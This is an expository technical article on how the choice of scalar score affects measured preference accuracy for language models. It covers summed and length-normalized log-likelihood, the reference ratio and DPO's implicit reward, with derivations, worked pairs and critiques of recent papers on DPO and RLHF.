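# How the choice of scalar score changes what preference accuracy says about a language model

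## Preference pairs and the scores used to rank them

Preference accuracy measures how often a language model's scores agree with recorded judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers collect these judgements mainly to train assistants, and researchers reuse them to test models. They compute one score for each response and check whether the preferred response scored higher. The score can be the response's total log-probability, its average log-probability per token, the difference between the model's log-probability and an earlier model's, or an energy. Researchers tend to call the resulting percentage "accuracy" whichever score they used, although the choice can change both the percentage and the ranking of models.

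### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole response is the product of these token probabilities:

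$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. Real responses often run to hundreds of tokens, which makes the product too small to handle comfortably, so in practice people use its natural logarithm. This turns the product into a sum, which in this example is −0.69 − 0.92 − 1.39 = −3.00.

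Anyone with access to a language model's token probabilities can feed in a response written by a person or another model and compute its probability, without having the model generate any text. Preference accuracy depends on this, because the responses in a test set usually weren't written by the model being tested.

### Pairs and accuracy

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). The label may come from one crowdworker, a vote among several, a stronger language model, or a rule such as "the code without the bug wins". For a score $S$ and a set of $K$ pairs, preference accuracy is

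$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \mathbf{1}[S(x_k, y_{w,k}) > S(x_k, y_{l,k})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[S(x_k, y_{w,k}) = S(x_k, y_{l,k})] \right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score that carries no information about the labels gets 50% on average.

Counting a tie as half correct keeps chance accuracy at 50%, even for a score that gives every response the same number. Published definitions differ. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) requires the chosen response to score strictly higher, so this constant score would get 0%. It would get 100% under the definition in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which also accepts equal scores. Exact ties should be uncommon between long responses, so the choice rarely changes a result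 by much.

Accuracy depends on the sign of the margin, $S(x, y_w) - S(x, y_l)$, but not on its size. When the score is a summed log-likelihood, a margin of $\log 2$ means that the model gives the chosen response twice the probability of the rejected one.

### The scores

Some scores compare the policy, which is the model being evaluated or trained, with a fixed reference model, usually the one from which preference training started. The table continues the three-token example, in which the policy gives the response a probability of 0.05. In the table, the reference model gives the same response a probability of 0.02, and the constant $\beta$, which the next subsection explains, is 0.1.

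| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood | $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ | −3.00 |
| Length-normalized log-likelihood | $\frac{1}{T} \log \pi(y \mid x)$ | −1.00 |
| Reference-ratio score | $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ | 0.92 |
| Per-token reference ratio | $\frac{1}{T}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$ | 0.31 |
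| Implicit reward | $\beta \left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$ | 0.09 |
| Energy, total | $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ | 3.00 |
| Energy, per token | $-\frac{1}{T} \log \pi(y \mid x)$ | 1.00 |

The summed log-likelihood is the easiest score to interpret because it is the log of the probability that the policy generates the response when sampling one token at a time. However, long responses tend to score badly whatever their quality, because every token's log-probability is zero or negative and adding a token therefore cannot raise the sum.

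The usual remedy is to divide the summed log-likelihood by the number of tokens, but recent papers differ on whether to do this. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) computes pairwise accuracy from the length-normalized log-likelihood because the sum favours shorter responses. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, defines "prefers" by the summed log-likelihood and also reports the normalized version. In some sentence pairs from its grammar tests, the grammatical sentence needs an extra word, and with the normalized score a model passed the test spuriously because of that added length.

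Chen and colleagues object to the average on the more basic ground that nobody has a clear way to sample from a length-normalized likelihood, so a ranking by it may not correspond to anything the model does when it generates text. They still report both the average and the sum. Their objection seems right, but it only challenges one interpretation of the average. It doesn't settle whether the average matches human judgements better than the sum does.

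The reference-ratio score is positive when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference model does. A response can have a high ratio and still be very improbable under both models. Using a different reference model changes the policy's score and may change its accuracy, even though the policy is the same.

Energies run in the opposite direction, with lower values for responses that fit the prompt better. The term comes from statistical physics, where a state with energy $E$ has probability proportional to $\exp(-E)$. Li uses the negative log-likelihood of a response, in total or per token, as its energy and ranks responses by the negative of that energy, which gives the same ranking as the corresponding log-likelihood. But an energy need not come from a normalized probability, and a model can assign energies to whole responses without assigning them probabilities.

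### Where the implicit reward comes from

The implicit reward has the same ingredients as the reference-ratio score, and it gets its name from a derivation that starts with a model of human choice. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supposes that each response has a hidden number $r(x, y)$, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards sets how often people choose one response over the other:

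$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give an even split, and a gap of 2 gives the better response about 88% of the choices.

The older way to train on preferences has two stages. Developers first fit an explicit reward model to the pairs. This is typically a language model with an added output layer that produces one number per response. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's expected reward, with a penalty, weighted by the constant $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model.

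Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known result, that the policy which solves the penalized problem exactly has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. That sum is very expensive to estimate. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

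$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves the first term on the right-hand side above, called the implicit reward, so the training objective can be written in terms of only the policy and the reference model. DPO trains the policy to make $\sigma$ of the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards as high as possible on the labelled pairs.

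Since $\beta$ is positive and the same for both responses, the implicit reward orders a pair exactly as the reference-ratio score does, so the two always give the same preference accuracy. The missing $Z(x)$ does not cancel when implicit rewards are compared across prompts, as it does within a pair. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

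The ratio may disagree with human judgement even though it is called an implicit reward. One can compute it for any policy, whether or not its developers used DPO, and every policy is by construction the best one for its own implicit reward. The preference pairs test whether that reward agrees with human judgement.

The formula for the "reward" also depends on the training method. *SimPO* (2024) introduces a method whose reward needs no reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives that reward as $\frac{\beta}{T} \log \pi(y \mid x)$, a length-normalized log-likelihood times a constant. "The accuracy of the reward" is therefore computed from different scores for a DPO model and a SimPO model.

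### What an accuracy figure estimates

Li sets out what all these percentages have in common. Behind the figure from a finite test set stands a population quantity,

$$A_M(P) = \Pr_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \sim P}\left[S_M(x, y_w) > S_M(x, y_l)\right]$$

which is the probability that model $M$, under score $S_M$, puts the chosen response first in a pair drawn at random from the distribution $P$. The measured accuracy is an estimate of this quantity. The model, the score and the distribution of pairs fix its value between them. Replacing the score while keeping the model and the pairs therefore produces an estimate of something else, and collecting more pairs will not bring the two figures together.

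Li concludes that authors should always report the scoring rule along with the accuracy. Without it, a result such as "72% on this benchmark" is incomplete, roughly like a temperature without a unit. Li's own experiments, on the Qwen2.5 family of models, use only the length-normalized log-likelihood. They therefore don't measure how much accuracy changes with the score. That accuracy depends on the score follows from its definition, but the size of the effect has to come from other work. Li also cautions against reading likelihood as preference, because common phrasing, familiar formatting or tokenization can make a response more probable without making it more useful, safer or more correct.

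The distribution of pairs, in practice, comes from a handful of public collections:

- **RewardBench.** Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, assembled 2,985 pairs on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, many with a checkable reason for the label such as a bug, and added some 17,200 pairs from older test sets.
- **UltraFeedback.** Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, gathered four responses to each of 63,967 instructions from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 rate them, which yields about 340,000 pairs.
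- **Anthropic HH-RLHF.** Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers converse with language models and pick the more helpful of two responses or, when probing for harm, the more harmful one.
- **AlpacaFarm.** Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, set aside 10,000 instructions and collected comparisons of model responses to them from both human annotators and prompted language models.

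The same accuracy can mean different things on different collections of pairs. Human annotators in AlpacaFarm agreed with one another about 66% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers about 63% of the time. Because of such disagreement, Lambert and colleagues put the practical ceiling on older test sets of this kind at 60 to 70%. An accuracy of 65% is close to the limit on those sets but leaves plenty of room for improvement on pairs of correct and buggy code.

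The responses in a pair also differ in length, which affects any likelihood score. Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that the chosen response is about as long as the rejected one or shorter, while Chen and colleagues note that the chosen response in preference data is usually longer.

The 50% baseline for random guessing applies only to pairs. On UltraFeedback, Chen and colleagues count a prompt as correct only if the model ranks all four responses in the right order, which random guessing does once in 24 tries on average.

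### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

For a model trained with DPO, two of the scores compete for the plain name "accuracy", and Chen and colleagues separate them. Ranking accuracy asks whether the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one:

$$\pi(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

Reward accuracy asks whether the chosen response has the higher implicit reward:

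$$\beta \left[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\right] > \beta \left[\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

Ranking accuracy compares the policy's probabilities for the two responses in a pair, while reward accuracy compares how far those probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The two are easier to tell apart in the older two-stage method, where reward accuracy is measured on the explicit reward model and ranking accuracy on the policy trained with reinforcement learning.

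Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from the ratio. This is a good argument when the goal is to learn about the model's own output. It is weaker when the goal is to use a DPO model to grade other models' responses, as RewardBench does. The implicit reward is the natural score for that purpose.

Both measures are probably called "accuracy" because of the history of reward models. Each is the share of correct answers in a two-way classification, and the term was unambiguous for an explicit reward model because it produces only one score. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy on fixed sets of pairs as still the main measure for reward models, and it counts DPO models, with their implicit rewards, as reward models.

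Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, lists a metric called "rewards/accuracies", the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* calls the same measure "accuracy". *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* uses "pairwise accuracy" for a figure computed from the policy's length-normalized log-likelihood, without a reference model. These scores can rank the same pair differently, so a reader who sees an accuracy of 70% in a DPO training log cannot tell how often the policy itself gives the chosen response the higher probability.

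## When two scores must agree and when they can disagree

If two scores order the responses in every preference pair the same way, they give the same accuracy, so it only needs to be measured with one of them. Simple algebra is often enough to establish that the orderings match. When the orderings can differ, the same algebra identifies the pairs where this can happen.

### Changes that never affect accuracy

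Two scores $S$ and $S'$ must give the same accuracy if $S'(x, y) = f_x(S(x, y))$, where $f_x$ is strictly increasing and may differ from prompt to prompt. Such a function preserves the order of responses to the same prompt, so the chosen response wins under $S'$ exactly when it wins under $S$, and ties stay ties.

This rule covers taking the logarithm of a probability, multiplying by the positive constant $\beta$, and adding a term that depends only on the prompt, such as $\beta \log Z(x)$. It does not cover dividing by the number of tokens, because the two responses to a prompt usually differ in length.

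*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes this invariance a training goal. A reward model that only has to pick out better responses needs to match the true reward only up to a monotonic transformation, which the paper calls order consistency. The equivalence that Rafailov and colleagues use is stricter because it also preserves the size of every margin, and therefore the optimal policy. Doubling every reward changes the optimal policy but not the accuracy, so two reward functions with identical accuracy can still train different models.

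None of this holds across prompts, where $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not cancel. If one response has an implicit reward of 0.9 and a response to another prompt has 0.4, either may have the higher full reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the same prompt-dependent constant for diffusion models, where it also cancels only when comparing two outputs for the same prompt.

*The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (Malladi, 2024) points out that $Z(x)$ may not exist, because it sums over arbitrarily long responses and can diverge if the reward keeps growing with length. This is a gap in the derivation of the implicit reward, but one can still compute the reference-ratio score of a particular pair.

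When a DPO model's reference model is unavailable, Zang and colleagues set $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = 1$ for every response. The implicit reward then becomes $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which orders responses exactly as the summed log-likelihood does. By the same rule, a published column of reward accuracies computed this way contains ranking accuracy for models without an available reference and reward accuracy for the rest.

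### Where the reference model changes the answer

Write $m$ for the policy's log-likelihood margin on a pair and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's:

$$m = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x), \qquad m_{\text{ref}} = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Subtracting the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's and regrouping the four logarithms gives

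$$\text{implicit-reward margin} = \beta\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})$$

The likelihood ranks the pair correctly if $m > 0$, and the implicit reward does so if $m > m_{\text{ref}}$. Ties aside, the two disagree exactly when $m$ lies between 0 and $m_{\text{ref}}$, which means that the policy orders the pair as the reference model does but by a smaller margin. They agree if training reversed the order, or kept it and widened the margin.

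When the two scores disagree, either one can be correct. With $m_{\text{ref}} = -10$ and $m = -4$, the policy still gives the rejected response a higher likelihood, but by a smaller margin than the reference model did, so only the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. With $m_{\text{ref}} = 10$ and $m = 4$, only the likelihood does.

### Where length changes the answer

Log-likelihoods are negative, so it is easier to work with their sizes. Let $s_w = -\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ and $s_l = -\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, and let $T_w$ and $T_l$ be the two lengths in tokens. The sum picks the chosen response if $s_w < s_l$. The average picks it if $s_w / T_w < s_l / T_l$. Dividing through by $s_l$, and multiplying the second inequality by $T_w$, turns these into

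$$\text{sum: } \frac{s_w}{s_l} < 1, \qquad\qquad \text{average: } \frac{s_w}{s_l} < \frac{T_w}{T_l}$$

The sum and the average therefore disagree when $s_w / s_l$ lies between 1 and the length ratio $T_w / T_l$. When they disagree, the average picks the longer response and the sum picks the shorter one. Switching from the sum to the average can thus help only on pairs where the chosen response is longer, and hurt only on pairs where it is shorter.

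Dividing by length has a less predictable effect on the reference-ratio score, because that score can be positive or negative. If both responses have positive scores, the division favours the shorter response. If both scores are negative, it favours the longer one. If the signs differ, the order does not change.

Malladi justifies the average log-likelihood by modelling the annotator. Many preference labels come from language models, which tend to favour long responses. If such a model's reward is the response's length times some quality per token, then dividing by length recovers the quality. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says it worked backwards from the desired result. The derivation also sets quality per token equal to the average log-likelihood. Multiplying that by length gives the summed log-likelihood, which falls as responses get longer, so an annotator with that reward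 would favour short responses, contrary to the starting assumption. The argument gives a reason to correct for length, but it doesn't establish that dividing by the token count is the right correction.

### One pair under four scores

Suppose the chosen response has 120 tokens, with a summed log-likelihood of −108 under the policy and −117 under the reference model. The rejected response has 80 tokens, with −88 under the policy and −96 under the reference model.

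| Score | Chosen | Rejected | Response picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood | −108 | −88 | Rejected |
| Length-normalized log-likelihood | −108/120 = −0.90 | −88/80 = −1.10 | Chosen |
| Reference-ratio score | −108 + 117 = 9 | −88 + 96 = 8 | Chosen |
| Per-token reference ratio | 9/120 = 0.075 | 8/80 = 0.100 | Rejected |

Both derived conditions for disagreement hold here. The ratio $s_w / s_l$ is 108/88, or about 1.23. This is between 1 and the length ratio of 1.5, so the sum and the average disagree. The policy's margin of −20 is negative but greater than the reference model's margin of −21, so the likelihood and the implicit reward also disagree.

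The policy gives the rejected response about 500 million times the probability of the chosen one ($e^{20}$), compared with about 1.3 billion times under the reference model. Preference training has therefore moved the policy slightly in the right direction. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit-reward margin is 0.1, which corresponds under the Bradley-Terry formula to a 52.5% chance that a person prefers the chosen response. Reward accuracy counts this pair as fully correct.

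Training reduced the per-token margin in favour of the chosen response. The reference model's averages were −0.975 for the chosen response and −1.20 for the rejected one, a margin of 0.225, and the policy's margin is 0.20. The rejected response gained more per token, so it scores higher on the per-token reference ratio, even though the chosen response still has the higher average under the policy.

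None of the four results comes from an error in computation or labelling, and which one to use depends on what one wants to know. To find out which of these two exact texts the policy is more likely to generate, one compares their summed log-likelihoods.

### A level and a change

Likelihood measures how probable a response is under the policy, while the reference ratio measures how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model. If the policy and the reference model are the same, every reference ratio is zero, as *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) notes for the policy from which training starts. Every pair is then a tie, so reward accuracy is 50% when ties count as half, even if the model's likelihood ranks 90% of the pairs correctly.

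A policy can also reach a respectable reward accuracy without learning anything about preferences. Suppose a reference model ranks 60% of pairs correctly by summed log-likelihood. Raising each response's probability to the power 1.1 and renormalizing gives a policy with margins $m = 1.1\,m_{\text{ref}}$. Its reference-ratio margin $m - m_{\text{ref}}$ has the same sign as $m_{\text{ref}}$ for every pair, so its reward accuracy is 60%. If the power is 0.9 instead, the sign is reversed and the reward accuracy is 40%. Both policies order every pair as the reference model did, so their ranking accuracy is 60%.

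Neither kind of accuracy shows whether the chosen response became more probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) considers a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and shows that the DPO loss can fall while both probabilities decrease. If they drop to 0.2 and 0.01, for example, the chosen response goes from 4 times as probable as the rejected one to 20 times, and both scores rank the pair correctly. But the policy is now half as likely to produce the chosen response, and most of its probability is now on responses outside the pair.

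If the summed log-likelihoods of both responses fall by the same amount, the margins under the sum and the reference ratio stay the same, but the per-token average shifts in favour of the longer response. Suppose the chosen response has 120 tokens and a summed log-likelihood of −132, and the rejected one has 80 tokens and a sum of −80. The averages are −1.10 and −1.00, so the rejected response scores higher. If both sums fall by 80, the averages become −1.77 and −2.00, and the chosen response scores higher. On data where the chosen responses are mostly longer, a general loss of probability could therefore raise length-normalized accuracy without changing accuracy under the other two scores.

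### How two models swap places

The length result says in which direction each pair can move, which is enough to show how a leaderboard can reverse. Let $q$ be the share of pairs whose chosen response is longer, and leave out pairs of equal length, on which the sum and the average always agree. Then

$$A = q\,A_{\text{longer}} + (1 - q)\,A_{\text{shorter}}$$

where $A_{\text{longer}}$ is the accuracy on pairs with a longer chosen response and $A_{\text{shorter}}$ the accuracy on the rest. Here are two invented models on 100 pairs, with the number each ranks correctly:

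| Pairs | Model A, sum | Model A, average | Model B, sum | Model B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with longer chosen response | 18 | 42 | 24 | 33 |
| 40 with shorter chosen response | 36 | 20 | 34 | 26 |
| All 100 | 54 | 62 | 58 | 59 |

Model B leads by four points under the sum and trails by three under the average. Switching from the sum to the average raises both models' accuracy on the 60 pairs where the chosen response is longer and lowers it on the other 40, because averaging can only change an ordering in favor of the longer response. Model A's orderings depend more on length, so its accuracy changes more on both groups. Since the chosen response is longer in most pairs, the net effect favors Model A.

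If the success rates stay the same but 40 chosen responses are longer and 60 are shorter, model B leads under both scores, by 67% to 66% and by 61% to 58%. Whether the two scores rank the models differently therefore depends on both the models and the test set. RewardBench and ordinary preference data have different length mixes, so a reversal on one may not appear on the other. Reporting $A_{\text{longer}}$ and $A_{\text{shorter}}$ separately would let readers calculate overall accuracy for any mix.

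On average, random labelling errors can't cause this kind of swap. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the fact that reversing a label negates the margin. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, an accuracy of $A$ becomes $\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)A$ for every score. With 20% wrong labels, true accuracies of 70% and 60% become 62% and 56%, so their order stays the same. Errors that depend on length can change the order, because they favour some scores over others.

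### The ideal policy keeps the reference model's odds

Chen and colleagues prove that likelihood and implicit reward can disagree even after perfect preference training. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the training data contain the true share $\alpha$ of people who prefer the chosen response, and that the policy reaches the exact optimum of either DPO or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older two-stage method).

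The proof for RLHF takes three steps. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Subtracting this equation for the rejected response from the one for the chosen response removes $Z(x)$ and leaves the reference model's margin plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap equals $\log \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}$. Exponentiating gives the theorem:

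$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left( \frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ideal policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by a preference term. Its implicit reward is higher for the majority-preferred response in every pair, so its reward accuracy is 100% for any $\beta$. When the reference model ranks a pair incorrectly, the policy's likelihood ranks it correctly only if the preference term is large enough to reverse the reference model's ranking.

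In the worked pair, the reference model's margin is −21. If 75% of people prefer the chosen response and $\beta = 0.1$, the preference term adds $\log(3)/0.1$, about 11, so the ideal policy's margin is −10. That policy still gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. It would rank the chosen response first only if more than 89% of people preferred that response. With the preference rate still at 75%, halving $\beta$ to 0.05 would also be enough, since the preference term would then add about 22. So $\beta$ influences which policy training produces, even though it cancels when one scores a finished policy.

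Chen and colleagues use the theorem to compute an idealized ranking accuracy for several models on AlpacaFarm's validation pairs. With the summed log-likelihood, the idealized accuracy of the chat model Gemma 7B IT ranges from 67% to 100% depending on $\beta$, with a median of 93%. For Zephyr 7B DPO, it ranges from 90% to 100%. These idealized accuracies may be too high. When all raters agree, $\alpha = 1$ and the preference term is infinite, so the calculation substitutes a value just below 1. The preference term is then still large enough to overturn almost any error of the reference model, but unanimity among a few raters is weak evidence that nearly everyone would agree.

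The role of the reference model does not depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) drops the assumption and finds that DPO still modifies the reference policy, now according to the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the data.

### How low the loss has to go

Theorem 4.1 of the same paper concerns a policy at any stage of training. Let $c = -m_{\text{ref}}$, which is positive when the reference model prefers the rejected response. The DPO loss on the pair is

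$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m + c)\big)$$

This falls steadily as $m$ rises. The ranking becomes correct when $m$ reaches 0, and at that point the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. So the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, where $m = -c$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$ on every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as $m$ rises above $-20$, but the likelihood ranks it correctly only once the loss falls below 0.127. At $m = -10$, the loss has dropped by more than half, to 0.313, and the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher likelihood.

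| Reference model's error $c$ | Loss needed at $\beta = 0.1$ | Predicted preference for the chosen response at that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

The last column, $\sigma(\beta c)$, links the two theorems because the ideal policy of Theorem 3.1 ranks the pair correctly only if the true share $\alpha$ exceeds this percentage. If $c = 20$ and people split 75 to 25, a policy that ranks the pair correctly by likelihood has become more confident in the label than people's preferences justify. Low ranking accuracy after DPO therefore doesn't always mean that the policy needs more training.

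Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, any loss of at most 0.6 guarantees that the policy does too. Their proof also works up to 0.693, the loss at the start of training, because any policy at or below that loss has a margin at least as large as the reference model's.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss, has a comparable limit. At zero loss, it raises the margin by exactly $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant set in advance. With $\tau = 0.1$, the increase is 5, so the worked pair's margin would go from −21 to −16 and the model would still rank the pair incorrectly.

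Chen and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can make it nearly impossible for DPO to correct the order. The theorem itself only locates the threshold. Whether training reaches it is an empirical question that depends on the distribution of $c$. I would also be careful with the term "ranking errors", because $c$ is a difference between sums. If each token lowers the log-likelihood by about 1, a chosen response that is 40 tokens longer has a $c$ of about 40 from its length alone. In the worked pair, $c$ is 21, yet the chosen response already has the higher average log-likelihood per token under the reference model. Consistent with this, the pairs classed as hard to learn under the theorem are substantially longer than the easy ones.

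### Does a wrong likelihood ranking break DPO's equivalence to RLHF?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that it does. They start from the logarithmic form of Theorem 3.1,

$$m^* = m_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $m^*$ is the margin of the RLHF-optimal policy and $\Delta r$ is the true reward gap. If $m_{\text{ref}}$ is negative enough, $m^*$ is negative too, and the optimal policy prefers the rejected response. They say that DPO's derivation implicitly rules this case out, and that where it occurs DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives.

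The equation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. DPO's derivation substitutes one expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, and this substitution holds whatever the sign of $m^*$, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. The appendix instead bases the claim on a separate proof that shifting a little of the RLHF-optimal policy's probability from the rejected response to the chosen one lowers the DPO loss.

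The proof wrongly treats every label on the pair as favouring the chosen response. If every label did, the same shift would lower the loss on any pair, including those where the optimal policy prefers the chosen response, so DPO and RLHF would never coincide. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which the paper assumes, some labels favour the other response. When $\Delta r = 1$, for example, 73% of people prefer the chosen response. With labels in those proportions, the expected loss is 0.582 at the RLHF-optimal policy, and raising the implicit-reward margin from 1 to 1.2 increases it to 0.586. The loss is lowest at the RLHF-optimal policy, whatever the value of $m_{\text{ref}}$.

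One-sided labels matter in practice because most datasets have a single label per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the final policy depends on when training stops. But this is true whichever response the reference model prefers.

The paper is more useful on what happens before training stops. It defines an "undesirable" region, $m_{\text{ref}} < m < 0$, which is the region derived above where the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and the likelihood does not. It also shows that for very large $\beta$ the DPO loss divided by $\beta$ approaches $\max(0,\, m_{\text{ref}} - m)$, which is zero once the policy's margin reaches the reference model's. DPO's loss is thus a smoothed version of reward accuracy, and crossing $m = 0$ has no special effect on it.

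*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls the result "premature satisfaction". On pairs the reference model gets wrong, the learning signal weakens once the policy has improved on the reference model, even if the policy still prefers the rejected response. How much it weakens depends on $\beta c$. The weight on a pair's gradient is $\sigma(-\beta(m + c))$, which starts at 0.5 for every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, the weight is 0.12 when the margin $m$ reaches 0, and training can still make progress. With the same $\beta$ and $c = 50$, it is 0.007, and the pair has almost no influence left.

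Yang and colleagues report that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF-optimal policy would prefer the rejected response on 45.5% of pairs. This figure is little evidence of what humans prefer, because it mostly counts the pairs on which the reference model's summed log-likelihood is higher for the rejected response. The reference model's margins have a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward term $\Delta r / \beta$ averages only 0.20. Yang and colleagues' tests with deliberately worsened reference models show the same pattern. In one, the reference model prefers the rejected response on 53.2% of pairs, and the optimal policy would prefer it on 52.9%.

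The reward term also looks too small. An average of 0.20 at $\beta = 0.1$ means a reward gap of 0.02, which is a preference of only 50.5% in the Bradley-Terry formula, even though the dataset follows the recipe of *SimPO* and pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses. The reward model's scores are probably on a different scale from the one the formula requires. If 90% of people preferred the chosen response in each pair, the reward term would be about 22. Assuming that the reference model's margins are roughly normally distributed, the figure would then drop from 45.5% to around 28%. That would still be a lot of pairs, but the estimate depends heavily on a scale that the paper does not calibrate.

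### Reversals that show up under both scores

In the cases so far, the implicit reward was right and the likelihood was wrong because of the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues describe a failure in which both are wrong. Theorem 3.1 assumes a policy flexible enough to represent any set of probabilities. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some implicit rewards. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data.

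Their example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, so response 2 is best and response 3 is worst. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely.

Comparisons of responses 1 and 3 push $\theta$ up because response 1 is the better of the two, while comparisons that involve response 2 push $\theta$ down. With 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and 5 of each other pair, DPO converges to $\theta = 0.40$ and gives the three responses probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. Response 2, the best response, becomes the least likely, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.895. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO converges to $\theta = -0.43$, response 2 is the most likely, with probability 0.48, and the expected reward rises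 from 1 to 1.17.

The reference model is uniform, so $m_{\text{ref}} = 0$ on every pair, and likelihood and implicit reward must agree. Changing the score therefore cannot reveal this error, but changing the test set can. The policy trained on unbalanced data ranks one of the three pairs correctly, or 33%. On a test set with the same imbalance as the training data, that pair makes up 50 of 60 comparisons, so the accuracy is 83%.

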